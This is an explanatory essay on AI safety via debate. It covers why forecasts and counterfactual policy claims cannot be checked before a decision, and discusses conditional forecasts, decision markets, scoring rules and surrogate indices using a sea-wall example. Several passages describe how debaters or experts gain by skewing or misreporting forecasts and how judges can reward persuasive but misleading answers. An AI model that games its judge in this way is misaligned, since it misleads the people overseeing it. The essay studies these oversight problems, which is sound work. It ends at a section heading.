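# Factual claims that cannot be checked in time when AI systems debate policy

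## Why some factual claims in a policy debate cannot be checked before the decision

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than their human overseers. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge's verdict determines which answer people believe and, during training, which debater is rewarded. Proponents hope that a judge who could not have found the right answer alone will recognise it once a capable opponent has had a chance to attack the wrong one.

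Many policies depend on factual claims that nobody can check before the decision, because they are long-range forecasts or claims about what the policy would change. The answers come years after the vote, or never. This is a problem for people who design debates, who often separate factual claims (what is or will be the case) from value claims (what matters and how much) in the hope of settling at least the facts.

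### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a gap in human supervision. People can demonstrate some tasks to a machine, and they can grade others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. For harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether the finished answer is good, because its flaw is too subtle. Another AI system could point out the flaw, but that criticism might be wrong. The system that gave the answer should therefore get to reply, and its critic should get to reply to that.

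In the debate game proposed by Irving and colleagues, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater has any reason to let the other's mistake pass. The scheme depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of the game, but they treat the truth of this claim in any given setting as an empirical question.

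*AI safety via debate* uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice, one of the debaters, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. Neither lists every consideration, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperature. Each picks the argument most likely to win, so if Alice is a strong debater and still loses on passports, the judge has some evidence that her other objections would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

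OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, described debaters who disagree as focusing on "simpler and simpler factual disputes" until they reach a claim that the judge can decide directly. The passport example works because it stops at such a claim, which a call to the passport office would settle.

Irving and colleagues point out that a debate over whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the debaters saw it land and the judge never will. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay by Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell, therefore requires experiments to include some facts that the judge either recognises as true once a debater presents them or can look up. Irving and Askell want to use debate for questions that have no other source of truth, since developers who had one would simply train on it. But they acknowledge that without one,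 nobody can measure whether the debate produced the right answer, so experimenters have to begin with questions whose answers they already know.

### Separating the facts from the values

The case for splitting policy questions in this way is much older than AI. Friedman (1966), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay that first appeared in 1953, argued that any policy conclusion rests on a prediction about the consequences of doing one thing rather than another. Two people may agree on the prediction and still disagree about the policy, because one of them likes the consequences and the other does not. Friedman ventured, however, that disinterested citizens in the Western world of his day, and Americans especially, quarrelled about economic policy mostly because they made different predictions. He took the minimum wage as his example. Both camps want workers to earn a living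 wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will reduce poverty, and opponents predict that it will increase poverty by putting people out of work. If he was right, better economics could dissolve much of the quarrel, whereas over basic values, he thought, people can "ultimately only fight". (He added that his diagnosis was itself an empirical claim, open to evidence.)

About two decades later, in 1976, a task force of a US presidential advisory group turned the idea into a proposal for a "science court". Human experts would act as advocates, arguing the disputed facts behind a public decision before scientifically trained judges from other fields, with something like cross-examination. According to the summary in *Science Court Experiment*, the court would not make or recommend the decision. Its judges were to keep value preferences out of the advocates' statements, and they could also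 find that scientific knowledge was still insufficient.

Designers of AI debate have drawn a similar line, partly because they worry about the judge's biases. In 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), outlined how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. It limits the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes questions that involve value judgements, partly because people should have less systematic bias on the questions that remain. OpenAI also left value-laden questions, where the judge's own biases come into play, for later tests. This line may not be reliable, since *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* maintains that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values when building machine-learning models.

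Even if factual questions can be separated from questions of value, the separation helps only if people can check the factual claims, and Friedman acknowledged that this can be slow in the social sciences. He thought economists should test a hypothesis by comparing its predictions with experience. But they can seldom run controlled experiments, so they rely on whatever evidence events provide, which is indirect and takes long chains of reasoning to interpret. Unsuccessful hypotheses, he wrote, are "seldom downed for good". That may be tolerable in a science, but a council that votes in the spring has to act on whichever hypotheses have not yet been rejected.

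### A city and its sea wall

In a hypothetical case that leaves out questions of value, a coastal city must decide whether to build a sea wall that costs 2 billion. Over the relevant period, seas will rise either fast or slowly, and the city's flood losses (in billions) will depend on how fast the seas rise and whether the city builds the wall.

| | Seas rise fast | Seas rise slowly |
|---|---|---|
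| Losses without the wall | 10 | 2 |
| Losses with the wall | 6 | 1 |
| What the wall saves | 4 | 1 |

If everyone in the city is neutral about risk and counts a billion lost the same whoever loses it and whenever they lose it, no disagreement about values is left. The right choice is then the one with the lower expected cost.

Write p for the credence in a fast rise, that is, the probability that a person or system gives to it. The wall saves 4 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected saving is

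4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p.

The wall is worth building if its average savings, 1 + 3p, exceed its cost of 2, which happens when the probability p is greater than 1/3. At p = 0.2 the wall saves 1.6 on average, so the city does better without it. At p = 0.5 it saves 2.5, so the city should build it.

The break-even probability also determines which disagreements matter. Because it is a third, forecasters at 0.3 and 0.4 support opposite policies, while forecasters at 0.4 and 0.9 support the same one despite their very different views of the ocean. The debaters therefore need only persuade the judge that the probability is above or below a third.

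Suppose Alice argues for the wall and Bob against it, and both accept the cost and all the loss figures. The debate quickly narrows, as it is designed to, to whether the probability of a fast rise in sea level is above one third, since the decision depends on that. The judge can't settle this with a phone call, as they could with the passport question. Unlike with the hidden coin, there is some evidence the judge can examine. They can check whether Alice correctly quoted the tide gauge records and measurements of melting ice, but they can't look up what those imply for the sea level decades from now.

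### Deadlines for the verdict and for the reward

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses almost exactly this kind of question to explain what debate is for. The paper compares proposals for building safe AI by drawing each one as a diagram of how things such as the system's answers, the state of the world and the reward affect each other. Most of the question-answering systems it describes before debate need someone to find out whether the answer was correct. It then gives the example of asking a system for the best way to solve climate change, where the aim is a healthy climate a hundred years from now. In principle, people could follow the system's suggestion for a century and see whether it worked, but that is probably too long to wait before rewarding a system in training, and following bad advice would have done the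 world serious harm.

Proponents of debate say it avoids the need to wait for a policy's results before rewarding an AI system. Two systems each propose a course of action and argue against the other's, and whichever convinces the user is rewarded immediately. Proponents say this gives the user a powerful way to find flaws in any suggestion, but they acknowledge that it does not guarantee the winning answer is correct.

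In the passage's description of debate, the reward depends on the user's judgement and not on what later happens to the climate. The reward can therefore come quickly, but the climate can never correct it. If judges tend to find a certain kind of century-long forecast too persuasive, debaters who make such forecasts will go on winning, and no outcome will ever reduce their reward. The passage supports debate as a way to train systems on distant questions without waiting, but it neither claims nor gives any reason to think that the verdicts on those questions will be accurate.

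The city needs a verdict before the council votes, and the developer needs a reward while training is still under way. The training deadline is hard to meet partly because training may require so much human input. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* could not rule out that aligning a very capable system would take millions, or tens of millions, of short human interactions. In UK AISI's sketch, retraining continues after deployment, and the safety argument depends on how much harm the system can do before the next round.

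A claim about next year's construction prices cannot be checked before a vote this spring, but it can be checked in time to train later debaters. A twenty-year-old forecast whose outcome is now known could also be useful in training, but it does not help today's council. A claim about the sea level at the end of the century cannot be checked in time for either the vote or the training.

A council also cannot escape the training deadline by running its own debates. Irving and colleagues point out that debate is needed for training, but a trained system can state its answer without debating. The council may then read a recommendation that no opponent has challenged, and whose quality depends on what was rewarded in training months earlier, on other questions.

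If the council waits to see how fast the sea rises, the city has no wall in the meantime. If p is above one third, waiting has an expected cost, as any other choice does. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that when a system recognises that it doesn't know, it can often fall back on inaction, or people can delay and gather more data, which may not be optimal but is hopefully safe. The essay also gives the counterexample of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must immediately swerve left or right. The council faces a slower version of the same problem.

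### When the ground truth arrives

How serious this problem is depends on the claim. Factual claims in a policy debate differ in when, if ever, anyone learns the ground truth (the actual answer, which shows whether the claim was right).

| When the ground truth arrives | Example of a claim | What people eventually see |
|---|---|---|
| After the decision | Seas will rise fast this century | The sea level, decades after the vote |
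| Never for this case, but on average over many cases | Flood warnings will cut this household's losses | The average gap between households with and without warnings |
| Never | A different climate treaty would have kept the seas lower | The one history that happened |

Claims that resolve late, after the decision, are the least troublesome because someone can record them and score them once the truth is known. Even so, the city will learn only whether the seas rose fast, not whether 0.4 was the right credence in a fast rise beforehand, since that outcome is compatible with any credence above zero.

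A prediction can also change the outcome it is judged against. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt and the system collects its full reward. Similarly, if the council reads a forecast that businesses will desert the harbour district within ten years, it might stop maintaining the harbour and make the forecast true. A forecast of sea level doesn't have this problem, because the council's beliefs don't affect the sea.

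Claims about what a policy would change face a deeper obstacle. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called it the fundamental problem of causal inference. Take a unit u, which could be a person, a school or a city. Let $Y_t(u)$ be the outcome if u gets the treatment, and $Y_c(u)$ the outcome if the same u gets the alternative. The effect of the treatment on u is the difference,

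$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$.

Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. In Holland's example, a fourth-grade pupil spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, then takes a test. The pupil has no score for the other programme. *Problem of causal inference*, a section of a textbook by the statistician Stef van Buuren, describes a patient called Joyce who gets the standard treatment and lives four more years. Her doctors will never know that she would have died after one year with the new surgery. Before she is treated, they have seen neither outcome. A judge in a policy debate always has to decide at that earlier stage, before either outcome can be observed.

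If the city builds the wall and seas rise fast, it will record losses of 6. Its accounts won't show the 10 it would have lost without the wall, or the resulting saving of 4. The city can observe at most one of the four loss figures on which the break-even probability depends, because the other three are for outcomes that didn't happen.

Holland described two ways to draw causal conclusions despite this problem, and both rely on assumptions that no one can test. One, which he called the scientific solution, is to assume that things stay the same from one occasion to the next. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off is probably right to feel sure of knowing both outcomes, but only because the room would otherwise have stayed as it was. They would lose that confidence if the light had already been flickering on its own. Engineers who work out what a past storm would have done to a city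 if a wall had been in place make similar but far more elaborate assumptions.

The statistical solution gives up on the single case. It uses many units, exposes some to the treatment and others to the alternative, and estimates the average effect

$T = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$,

where E stands for the average over the whole population. Each unit still shows only one outcome, but different units can inform the two averages. How people select the units for each group matters a great deal, as Holland stressed. An agency that sends flood warnings to a random half of ten thousand households can estimate quite well what warnings do on average. Whether they helped the household at number 12 remains unknown, and if debaters have argued about number 12, no later fact can mark either of them right.

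This would only partly work for sea walls. Some other coastal cities have walls, but there are not very many to compare, they differ in ways that affect flooding, and cities tend to build walls where the danger is greatest, so a plain comparison could make walls look useless or even harmful. Whether people can test claims about the wall's effect on average, or can never test them, depends on whether one accepts those other cities as comparable, which Alice and Bob could also debate.

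For some claims there is no population of cases to compare. There is one Earth, and it gets one climate policy at a time. Everitt and colleagues say that people could, in principle, follow the system's advice for a hundred years and judge whether the answer was right by whether the climate was healthy. But the question was how best to reach a healthy climate, and following one policy, for however long, would not show how the others would have turned out.

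By this standard, the sea-wall debate is an easier case. Alice and Bob accepted the loss figures and disagreed only about the sea, so their disagreement will eventually be settled, though too late for the council. If Bob had instead disputed the loss figure of 10 and the city had built the wall, that dispute could never have been settled.

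## Asking for forecasts conditional on each policy

If Alice and Bob disagree about what the wall itself would do, they can instead forecast how much the city will lose to floods if the council builds the wall and how much if it does not. These are conditional forecasts, which predict what will follow if something happens. The council will take only one of the two options, so the other forecast will never be scored and nobody will observe the policy's effect. But decades later the city's accounts will show its losses under the option the council took, and someone can then score the forecast that assumed it.

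The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that people bet on such pairs. In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, and a price of 30 cents suggests a 30 per cent chance. A decision market runs one such market for each option and, once the decision-maker has chosen, refunds all trades in the markets for the options not chosen. In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson compared the chance of war if the United States moves its troops with the chance if it does not, and suggested the same treatment for a company's share price with and without its chief executive. He calls government by such markets "futarchy".

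There is a good case for doing the same in a debate. If a debater gives the council a figure for each option, one of those figures can later be checked, whereas a claim that the wall "would work" is too vague to be proved wrong. Neither debater knows which option the council will take, so both seem to have reason to be careful with both figures. The figures are in the same units as the wall's price, so the judge can compare them with it without following the hydrology behind them. A developer who ran debates on several hundred policies would also collect one scored forecast from each.

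The pairs would also make forecasting more useful to governments. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that forecasting tournaments, in which organisers score many people on the same questions, have had little influence on policy partly because they mostly ask about trends. An accurate forecast of total COVID-19 deaths does not show a minister which policy to choose. The researchers want tournaments to ask how each policy would change the trend, but they warn against estimating this by subtracting one conditional forecast from another.

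### Why the gap between the forecasts is not the policy's effect

Their example is a mask mandate. A government asks forecasters how many people will die of COVID-19 if it requires masks for at least three months, and how many if it does not. The difference between the two forecasts may not equal the number of lives the mandate would save, because deaths may also increase support for mandates. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives can predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when the pandemic is bad.

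Economists call this problem endogeneity when they study past policies. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, described the mask example as the same problem "for the future instead of the past". Statisticians write P(A | B) for the probability of A given that one learns B has happened, and P(A | do(B)) for the probability of A if someone makes B happen. A conditional forecast gives P(A | B), but a council choosing a policy wants P(A | do(B)).

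The sea wall shows how large the difference can be. Suppose everyone's credence in a fast rise is 0.4, and everyone accepts the loss figures. Before it votes, the council will see a survey by its engineers that neither debater has seen. The survey is informative but imperfect, so the council will build the wall with probability 0.8 if seas are going to rise fast and 0.2 if they are going to rise slowly. The council therefore builds with probability

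0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

Learning that the council had built the wall would be evidence about how fast the sea will rise. The chance of a fast rise is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, given a wall, and 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14, given no wall. The expected losses (in billions) are calculated from those chances.

| | With the wall | Without the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast rise, given the council's choice | 0.73 | 0.14 |
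| Expected losses, given the council's choice | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Expected losses if the choice reveals nothing about the sea | 3.0 | 5.2 |

The wall cuts the city's losses by 2.2 on average, from 5.2 to 3.0, which is slightly more than its price of 2. But subtracting the two conditional forecasts makes the wall appear to add about 1.5 to losses, on top of its price. This is because a city that builds probably faces a fast rise, while a city that does not build probably doesn't. A city that builds would have lost 7.8 on average without its wall.

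Both conditional forecasts are nonetheless correct. If a thousand cities faced these odds, those with walls would lose about 4.6 on average and those without would lose about 3.1. A debater who gave these figures would have an excellent record, and would on average score better than one who gave 3.0 as the loss with a wall, which is the figure the council needs. Scoring conditional forecasts against outcomes therefore trains debaters to give the misleading pair, and more data will not correct this.

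### Rewording the question

Karger and colleagues address this problem by changing what forecasters suppose. They ask what would happen if the government implemented a mask mandate immediately, with all else equal in the short run, rather than "if the government mandates masks". Forecasters then no longer have to think about the political circumstances in which a mandate would pass. Forecasters also give a baseline forecast without the policy, and the difference between the two forecasts is, in theory, a direct estimate of the policy's effect.

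The word "immediately" matters because forecasters asked in March 2020 about a mandate starting in March 2021 would have to average over every state the pandemic might have reached by then. A plain forecast of deaths is an imperfect baseline because it includes some chance that the government will adopt the policy later anyway. Karger and colleagues therefore suggest that organisers could also ask what would happen if the policy were not implemented immediately.

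In the sea-wall debate, the judge would ask what losses to expect if the council signed the building contract this afternoon, before reading the survey. An honest debater would answer 3.0 with the wall and 5.2 without it. These numbers are right, but no later outcome will resolve them cleanly, because the council will actually vote in the spring. If it builds then, the city's engineers will probably have found something alarming, and scoring the forecast of 3.0 against the city's eventual losses would penalise a debater for answering correctly. The original claim would have resolved late, but the reworded one never resolves, which is why Karger and colleagues score forecasters against each other's forecasts instead.

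Choosing dates carefully keeps the question resolvable and removes part of the problem. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, discusses bets on a company's share price in two years if it dismisses its chief executive next month. A later fall in the price cannot cause the earlier dismissal. But suppose a billionaire has just bought the company and is rumoured to hate the chief executive and want to run the firm into the ground. A dismissal would make the rumour more credible, so the forecast price after a dismissal is low even if the chief executive is terrible. Dates do not help in the city example either, because the council already votes long before the sea rises and the survey still links the vote to the sea.

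### Conditioning on the common cause

Debaters can also hold fixed whatever influences both the decision and the outcome. For the wall, their four forecasts are the original loss figures, which are 6 for a fast rise and 1 for a slow rise with the wall, and 10 and 2 without it. The judge then weights fast and slow rises by 0.4 and 0.6 under both options, which gives expected losses of 3.0 with the wall and 5.2 without it. In the misleading pair, the weights were 0.73 and 0.27 with the wall but 0.14 and 0.86 without it.

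This works only if the debaters have identified the common cause. Dynomight, who describes the method using a chief executive's dismissal and a recession, dislikes it because the answer depends on how people define a recession. The method also requires people to account for everything that affects both the dismissal and the share price, and to leave out anything the dismissal affects. The wall example has one common cause, which everyone can name. But a city might also be more likely to build if it is rich, has recently flooded, or has a competent water department, and each of these could change its later losses. Each extra factor at least doubles the number of forecasts, and only one of them will resolve.

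The judge also needs a probability for a fast rise to weight the four forecasts, and that probability decides the case. The forecasts don't supply it, and Alice and Bob were already arguing about it before anyone suggested conditional forecasts.

### Choosing partly at random

Randomised trials make it unnecessary to list common causes, because a coin toss has no connection to the sea. A decision-maker can get much of the benefit without tossing a coin every time. In Dynomight's version, the decision-maker rolls a twenty-sided die. On 1 to 19, the bets are cancelled and the decision-maker does whatever seems best, which may include following the market. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. Because the bets count only after a 20, forecasters must use the same 0.4 chance of a fast rise under both options, which gives forecasts of 3.0 and 5.2.

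The city would take the worse option in one case in forty. At a credence of 0.4, the options differ by only 0.2 billion after including the wall's price, so the lottery costs 5 million on average. At a credence of 0.9, they differ by 1.7 billion, and the average cost is over 40 million. The lottery is therefore cheapest when the decision is close, which is also when a forecast is most useful. But the average cost may not reassure residents who learn that their city has no wall because of a die roll. Dynomight hopes that NATO will not randomise its decision on a no-fly zone over Ukraine.

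In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the proposals that would otherwise pass, because he thinks dropping a planned change at random does much less harm than adopting an unplanned one. A reader asked whether the forecasts would then have to be conditional on the random rejection, and the sea wall example suggests that they would. If the council abandons one planned wall in twenty at random, the forecast of losses for a city without a wall rises only from 3.1 to 3.3, because most cities without walls are still those whose surveys were reassuring. The forecast for a city whose wall was randomly rejected would be 7.8. Subtracting the 4.6 forecast for a city with a wall gives a saving of about 3.2, which is the wall's true effect in cities where the council had meant to build. That figure is right for a council that has read its survey and is about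 to build, but too high for one that has not yet read it.

### Scoring only the option that happens

Randomness is also necessary because of the forecasters' incentives. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. Earlier forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to forecast agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will invest in whichever has the better final forecast, and it pays experts for how much they improve the forecast for the option it chooses.

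If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not changed the forecast for wind. If the expert lies and says wind has no chance of a profit, the company picks solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the forecast for solar. The company ends up with the investment the expert considers worse. The scoring rule is proper, meaning that honesty would give the best expected score if the forecast could not influence the choice. Honesty does not give the best expected score here because the expert's report also determines which forecast the company will score.

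Chen and colleagues fix this with a decision scoring rule, which takes account of how likely the decision-maker was to choose each option. Let $\phi_a$ be the probability of choosing option a, and let $s_a$ be the ordinary proper score for the forecast about it. If the decision-maker chooses a, the expert receives $s_a/\phi_a$. The expected total over all the options is then

$\sum_a \phi_a \cdot \frac{1}{\phi_a} E(s_a) = \sum_a E(s_a)$,

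where E(s) is the score the expert expects on average. The chances cancel, so the expert expects the same total as if every option were going to happen and earn its own score. Steering the choice no longer pays, and honesty about every option does. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for all the questions if any of them might be the one and if unlikely questions count for proportionately more.

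The cancellation works only if every $\phi_a$ is above zero, and Chen and colleagues prove that every other scheme needs this too. If two experts disagree only about an option that the decision-maker will certainly not choose, any given report has the same expected score for both, so no rule can make honest reporting strictly best for both. The council must multiply the score for the no-wall forecast by 20 when it doesn't build, if its probability of building was 0.95. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, add that forecasters need not know the exact probabilities as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

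The method suits organisations that make many small decisions. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a scheme for forecasting whether published research findings would hold up if someone repeated the studies. Its organisers can afford to repeat only a few, so each study might get the same 5 per cent chance of being selected, and correct bets on the selected studies would pay twenty times as much. A city could do something similar with hundreds of drainage projects, but not with a single decision such as whether to wall off its harbour.

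The rule works only if the council really draws its option at random with the stated chances. If it announces a probability of 0.44 for the wall but actually follows its survey, the best-scoring forecast for a city with a wall is still 4.6. The rule can also require enormous payments. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kash and colleagues, showed that the most a decision-maker might have to pay has no upper limit as an option's chance approaches zero.

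The result also assumes that experts don't care which option wins, but debaters do care. Alice is rewarded when the judge accepts the case for the wall, so under any scoring rule she gains from skewing both forecasts in its favor, unless the scores are large enough to outweigh a win. Chen and colleagues mention a proposal to compensate experts when the decision-maker picks an option they like less. But compensating a debater for losing would remove the incentive to win, which debate depends on. A developer could instead train forecasting separately, with decision scores and no verdict.

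Chen and colleagues also analyse asking one expert for a recommendation and paying the expert according to the outcome, so that the expert does best when the decision-maker does. This needs no random choice. But the expert still can't be paid until the outcome is known, and the judge learns which option the expert favours without getting reliable forecasts for either.

### Can a decision market escape the problem?

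Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that even if the trouble comes from what the council knows and the forecasters don't, the council would not fix it by promising to do whatever the market favours. Suppose that traders buy contracts on two coins, and the coin with the higher-priced contract will be tossed. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59 per cent chance that the side is heads. Coin A is the better bet, but a trader should pay more for a contract on coin B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, they will push up its price, B will be tossed, and the contract will pay $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse, A will be tossed, and everyone who bought B will get a refund.

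Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can solve this for a market that cancels every bet when the price ends below a fixed threshold. The proof does not contradict Chen and colleagues, because their scheme never completely rules out an option.

A reader of Dynomight's ran the experiment, telling everyone what coin B was twenty-four hours before the market closed. Traders bid B far above A, although they knew that A was likelier to land heads. Once they learned the truth, the prices corrected themselves before the market closed. Dynomight then designed a version in which they might not. Each day, a random number between 1 and 30 determines whether the market closes at once (on a 1), whether the organisers reveal coin B (on a 2), or whether nothing happens. The closing and the revelation are equally likely to come first. If B is the favourite until then, a fair price U for its contract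 satisfies

U = ½(0.59) + ½(0.59 + 0.41U),

so U is about 74 cents, against 60 cents for the better coin. If the market happens to close first, it picks the wrong coin.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both set-ups produce badly biased prices and that it would be a mistake to base decisions on a naive reading of them. He traces the bias to an order of events in which traders set prices, then information comes out, and then someone decides. To avoid that order, he recommends that people who know what the decision-maker knows be free to trade, and that organisers announce the time of the decision just before it arrives. If nobody knows when that will be, he recommends that each day's market offer a third option, to wait. Traders would then price a toss of coin B today, with no chance of learning more first.

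The two sides therefore agree on the mechanism and disagree about how often it affects real decisions. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson calls the problem rare overall, but he bases this on diagrams of hypothetical share values and says he still hopes to run laboratory experiments. His claim looks weak for policy debates, because a council usually hears the arguments, commissions a survey and votes weeks later, which is the order he warns against. His remedies also conflict with the result about scoring. If the debaters have read the survey and it fully determines the council's choice, the choice reveals nothing new about the sea, but nobody will score a forecast for the option that the survey rules out.

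*No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* offers another defence, which relies on cancelling most markets at random. EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends acting on conditional probabilities like those these markets produce. A commenter objected that random cancellation works only for people who agree to take part. For example, someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple cannot make Apple roll a die before it sues. Similarly, a council can agree to random cancellation for its own decisions, but it cannot impose this on a neighbouring city whose sea wall would push more water towards the council's harbour.

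### What a judge can ask for

Suppose Bob, arguing against the wall, truthfully tells the judge that cities in this position lose 4.6 billion if they build and 3.1 billion if they do not, and that forecasts like his have an excellent record. The judge should ask what chance of a fast sea-level rise each forecast assumes. Bob must answer 0.73 if the city builds and 0.14 if it does not. The two should be the same, since a wall does not affect how fast the sea rises. The judge can then ask him to redo both forecasts with the same probability.

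This check needs some care with other policies. A mask mandate may itself change the number of infections, so two forecasts can properly assume different numbers next month, but they should assume the same number on the day the mandate begins. Before relying on any pair of forecasts, a judge can ask each debater what they would conclude about the world, apart from the policy's effects, if they heard that the government had adopted the policy. The gap between the forecasts is a reasonable estimate of the policy's effect if the answer is "nothing", but not if a debater would become more worried about the pandemic or the sea.

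A judge can also ask who will make the decision and what they will learn before making it, so that the debaters know where to look for a common cause. A good record on conditional forecasts shows that a debater can predict what happens in cities that build walls, but it is weak evidence that the debater knows what effect the walls have. Alice has every reason to point out the mistake in Bob's pair of forecasts, and a judge who would not have spotted it may well follow her explanation. Once Bob corrects the pair, he and Alice are back to arguing about the chance of a fast rise.

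## Using indicators that can be measured sooner

A proxy indicator is something people can measure soon and use as evidence about an outcome that comes late or never. Nobody can measure this century's sea-level rise before the council votes, but scientists can measure within a year how much ice a particular glacier loses. If Alice and Bob agree that heavy ice loss would make a fast rise more likely, part of their dispute depends on a fact the judge can look up, as in the passport example.

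Researchers in medicine and economics use records of many past cases to learn how an early measure relates to a late outcome. Forecasters often face questions with no past cases, so they have to judge which early events bear on the late outcome.

### Learning the link from past cases

A trial that measures deaths can take years, so medical researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure, which changes sooner and is usually correlated with the outcome they care about. In 2019 the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining many early measures into a "surrogate index", a single prediction of the later outcome.

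Take the agency that sends flood warnings to a random half of ten thousand households, and suppose it wants to know after one year how much the warnings will save over twenty. It starts with older records from other households, which show both an early measure (whether the household fitted flood barriers) and the late outcome. In those records, households with barriers lost 6,000 on average over twenty years, and households without them lost 10,000. The agency then counts barriers in its own experiment and finds them in 50 per cent of the warned households and 20 per cent of the others. Its predicted losses are

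warned: 0.5 × 6,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 8,000

not warned: 0.2 × 6,000 + 0.8 × 10,000 = 9,200.

The difference of 1,200 per household is the estimated saving, and the agency has it nineteen years early. The calculation is the same with more measures. If S stands for all the early measures, X for what the agency knew about a household beforehand and Y for its late losses, the surrogate index is

$\mu(S, X) = E(Y \mid S, X)$,

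which is the average late loss among older households with the same S and X. The estimated effect is the difference between the average index in the two groups.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. First, whether a household gets warnings must be unrelated to what it would lose anyway, which the random draw ensures. Second, the link between barriers and losses must be the same in the old records as in the experiment, and it would not be if the sea had risen in the meantime. The third and most demanding assumption, surrogacy, is that the warnings affect losses only through the early measures. This means that among similar households with the same barriers, those that received warnings later lose as much on average as those that did not.

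*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways surrogacy can fail. First, the policy may affect the outcome in a way the early measure doesn't capture. If warned households also move their cars uphill, warnings save more than 1,200. Adding more early measures, such as where people park, reduces this problem. Second, something unrecorded may influence both the early measure and the late outcome. If the households that fitted barriers in the old records were more careful, they would have lost less even without barriers, and 1,200 is too high.

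The method has done well in several cases where researchers could check its estimates against the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues found that in a California job-training experiment, employment rates from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared estimates from a surrogate index with a company's actual revenue over 18 months and found no detectable difference between them after the first month. The index was more useful than early revenue alone. When the researchers chose whom to target by revenue from the first one to six months, the results were not detectably better than the company's existing practice.

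In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 Netflix experiments to test whether 14 days of data would have supported the same conclusions as the effects measured on day 63. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95 per cent of the time. That figure overstates how well the early data works if many of the experiments had no detectable effect, since agreement is easy in those cases. The early data identified 79 per cent of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results by one calculation, and 65 per cent by another.

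Netflix's early measure was the same outcome it wanted to predict, observed seven weeks sooner, and the company has run many similar experiments. A city with one harbour has no such set of experiments to draw on. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), practitioners in industry also use "surrogate index" for any calculation that turns short-run effects into a long-run estimate, including an early effect multiplied by a conversion factor. When a debater cites a surrogate index, the judge should ask which past cases the conversion came from.

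### When the indicator improves and the outcome gets worse

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them saved lives. The trial randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed in an initial test, so by the early measure the treatment had already worked in everyone it compared. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

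The link between extra beats and death was real, and records of untreated patients would have confirmed it. But the drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms, which the count of extra beats did not measure. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* describes a milder version, in which a change increases short-term engagement but makes people less likely to stay in the long term.

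Debate would have helped here, up to a point. A debater arguing against the drugs would have had good reason to look for a second route, and could have suggested that the drugs might disturb the heart in other ways. The judge would then have known that the case for the drugs depended on an assumption, but could not have found out whether the second route mattered without a trial that counted deaths. Most policies will never have such a trial.

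### What an indicator is worth to the council

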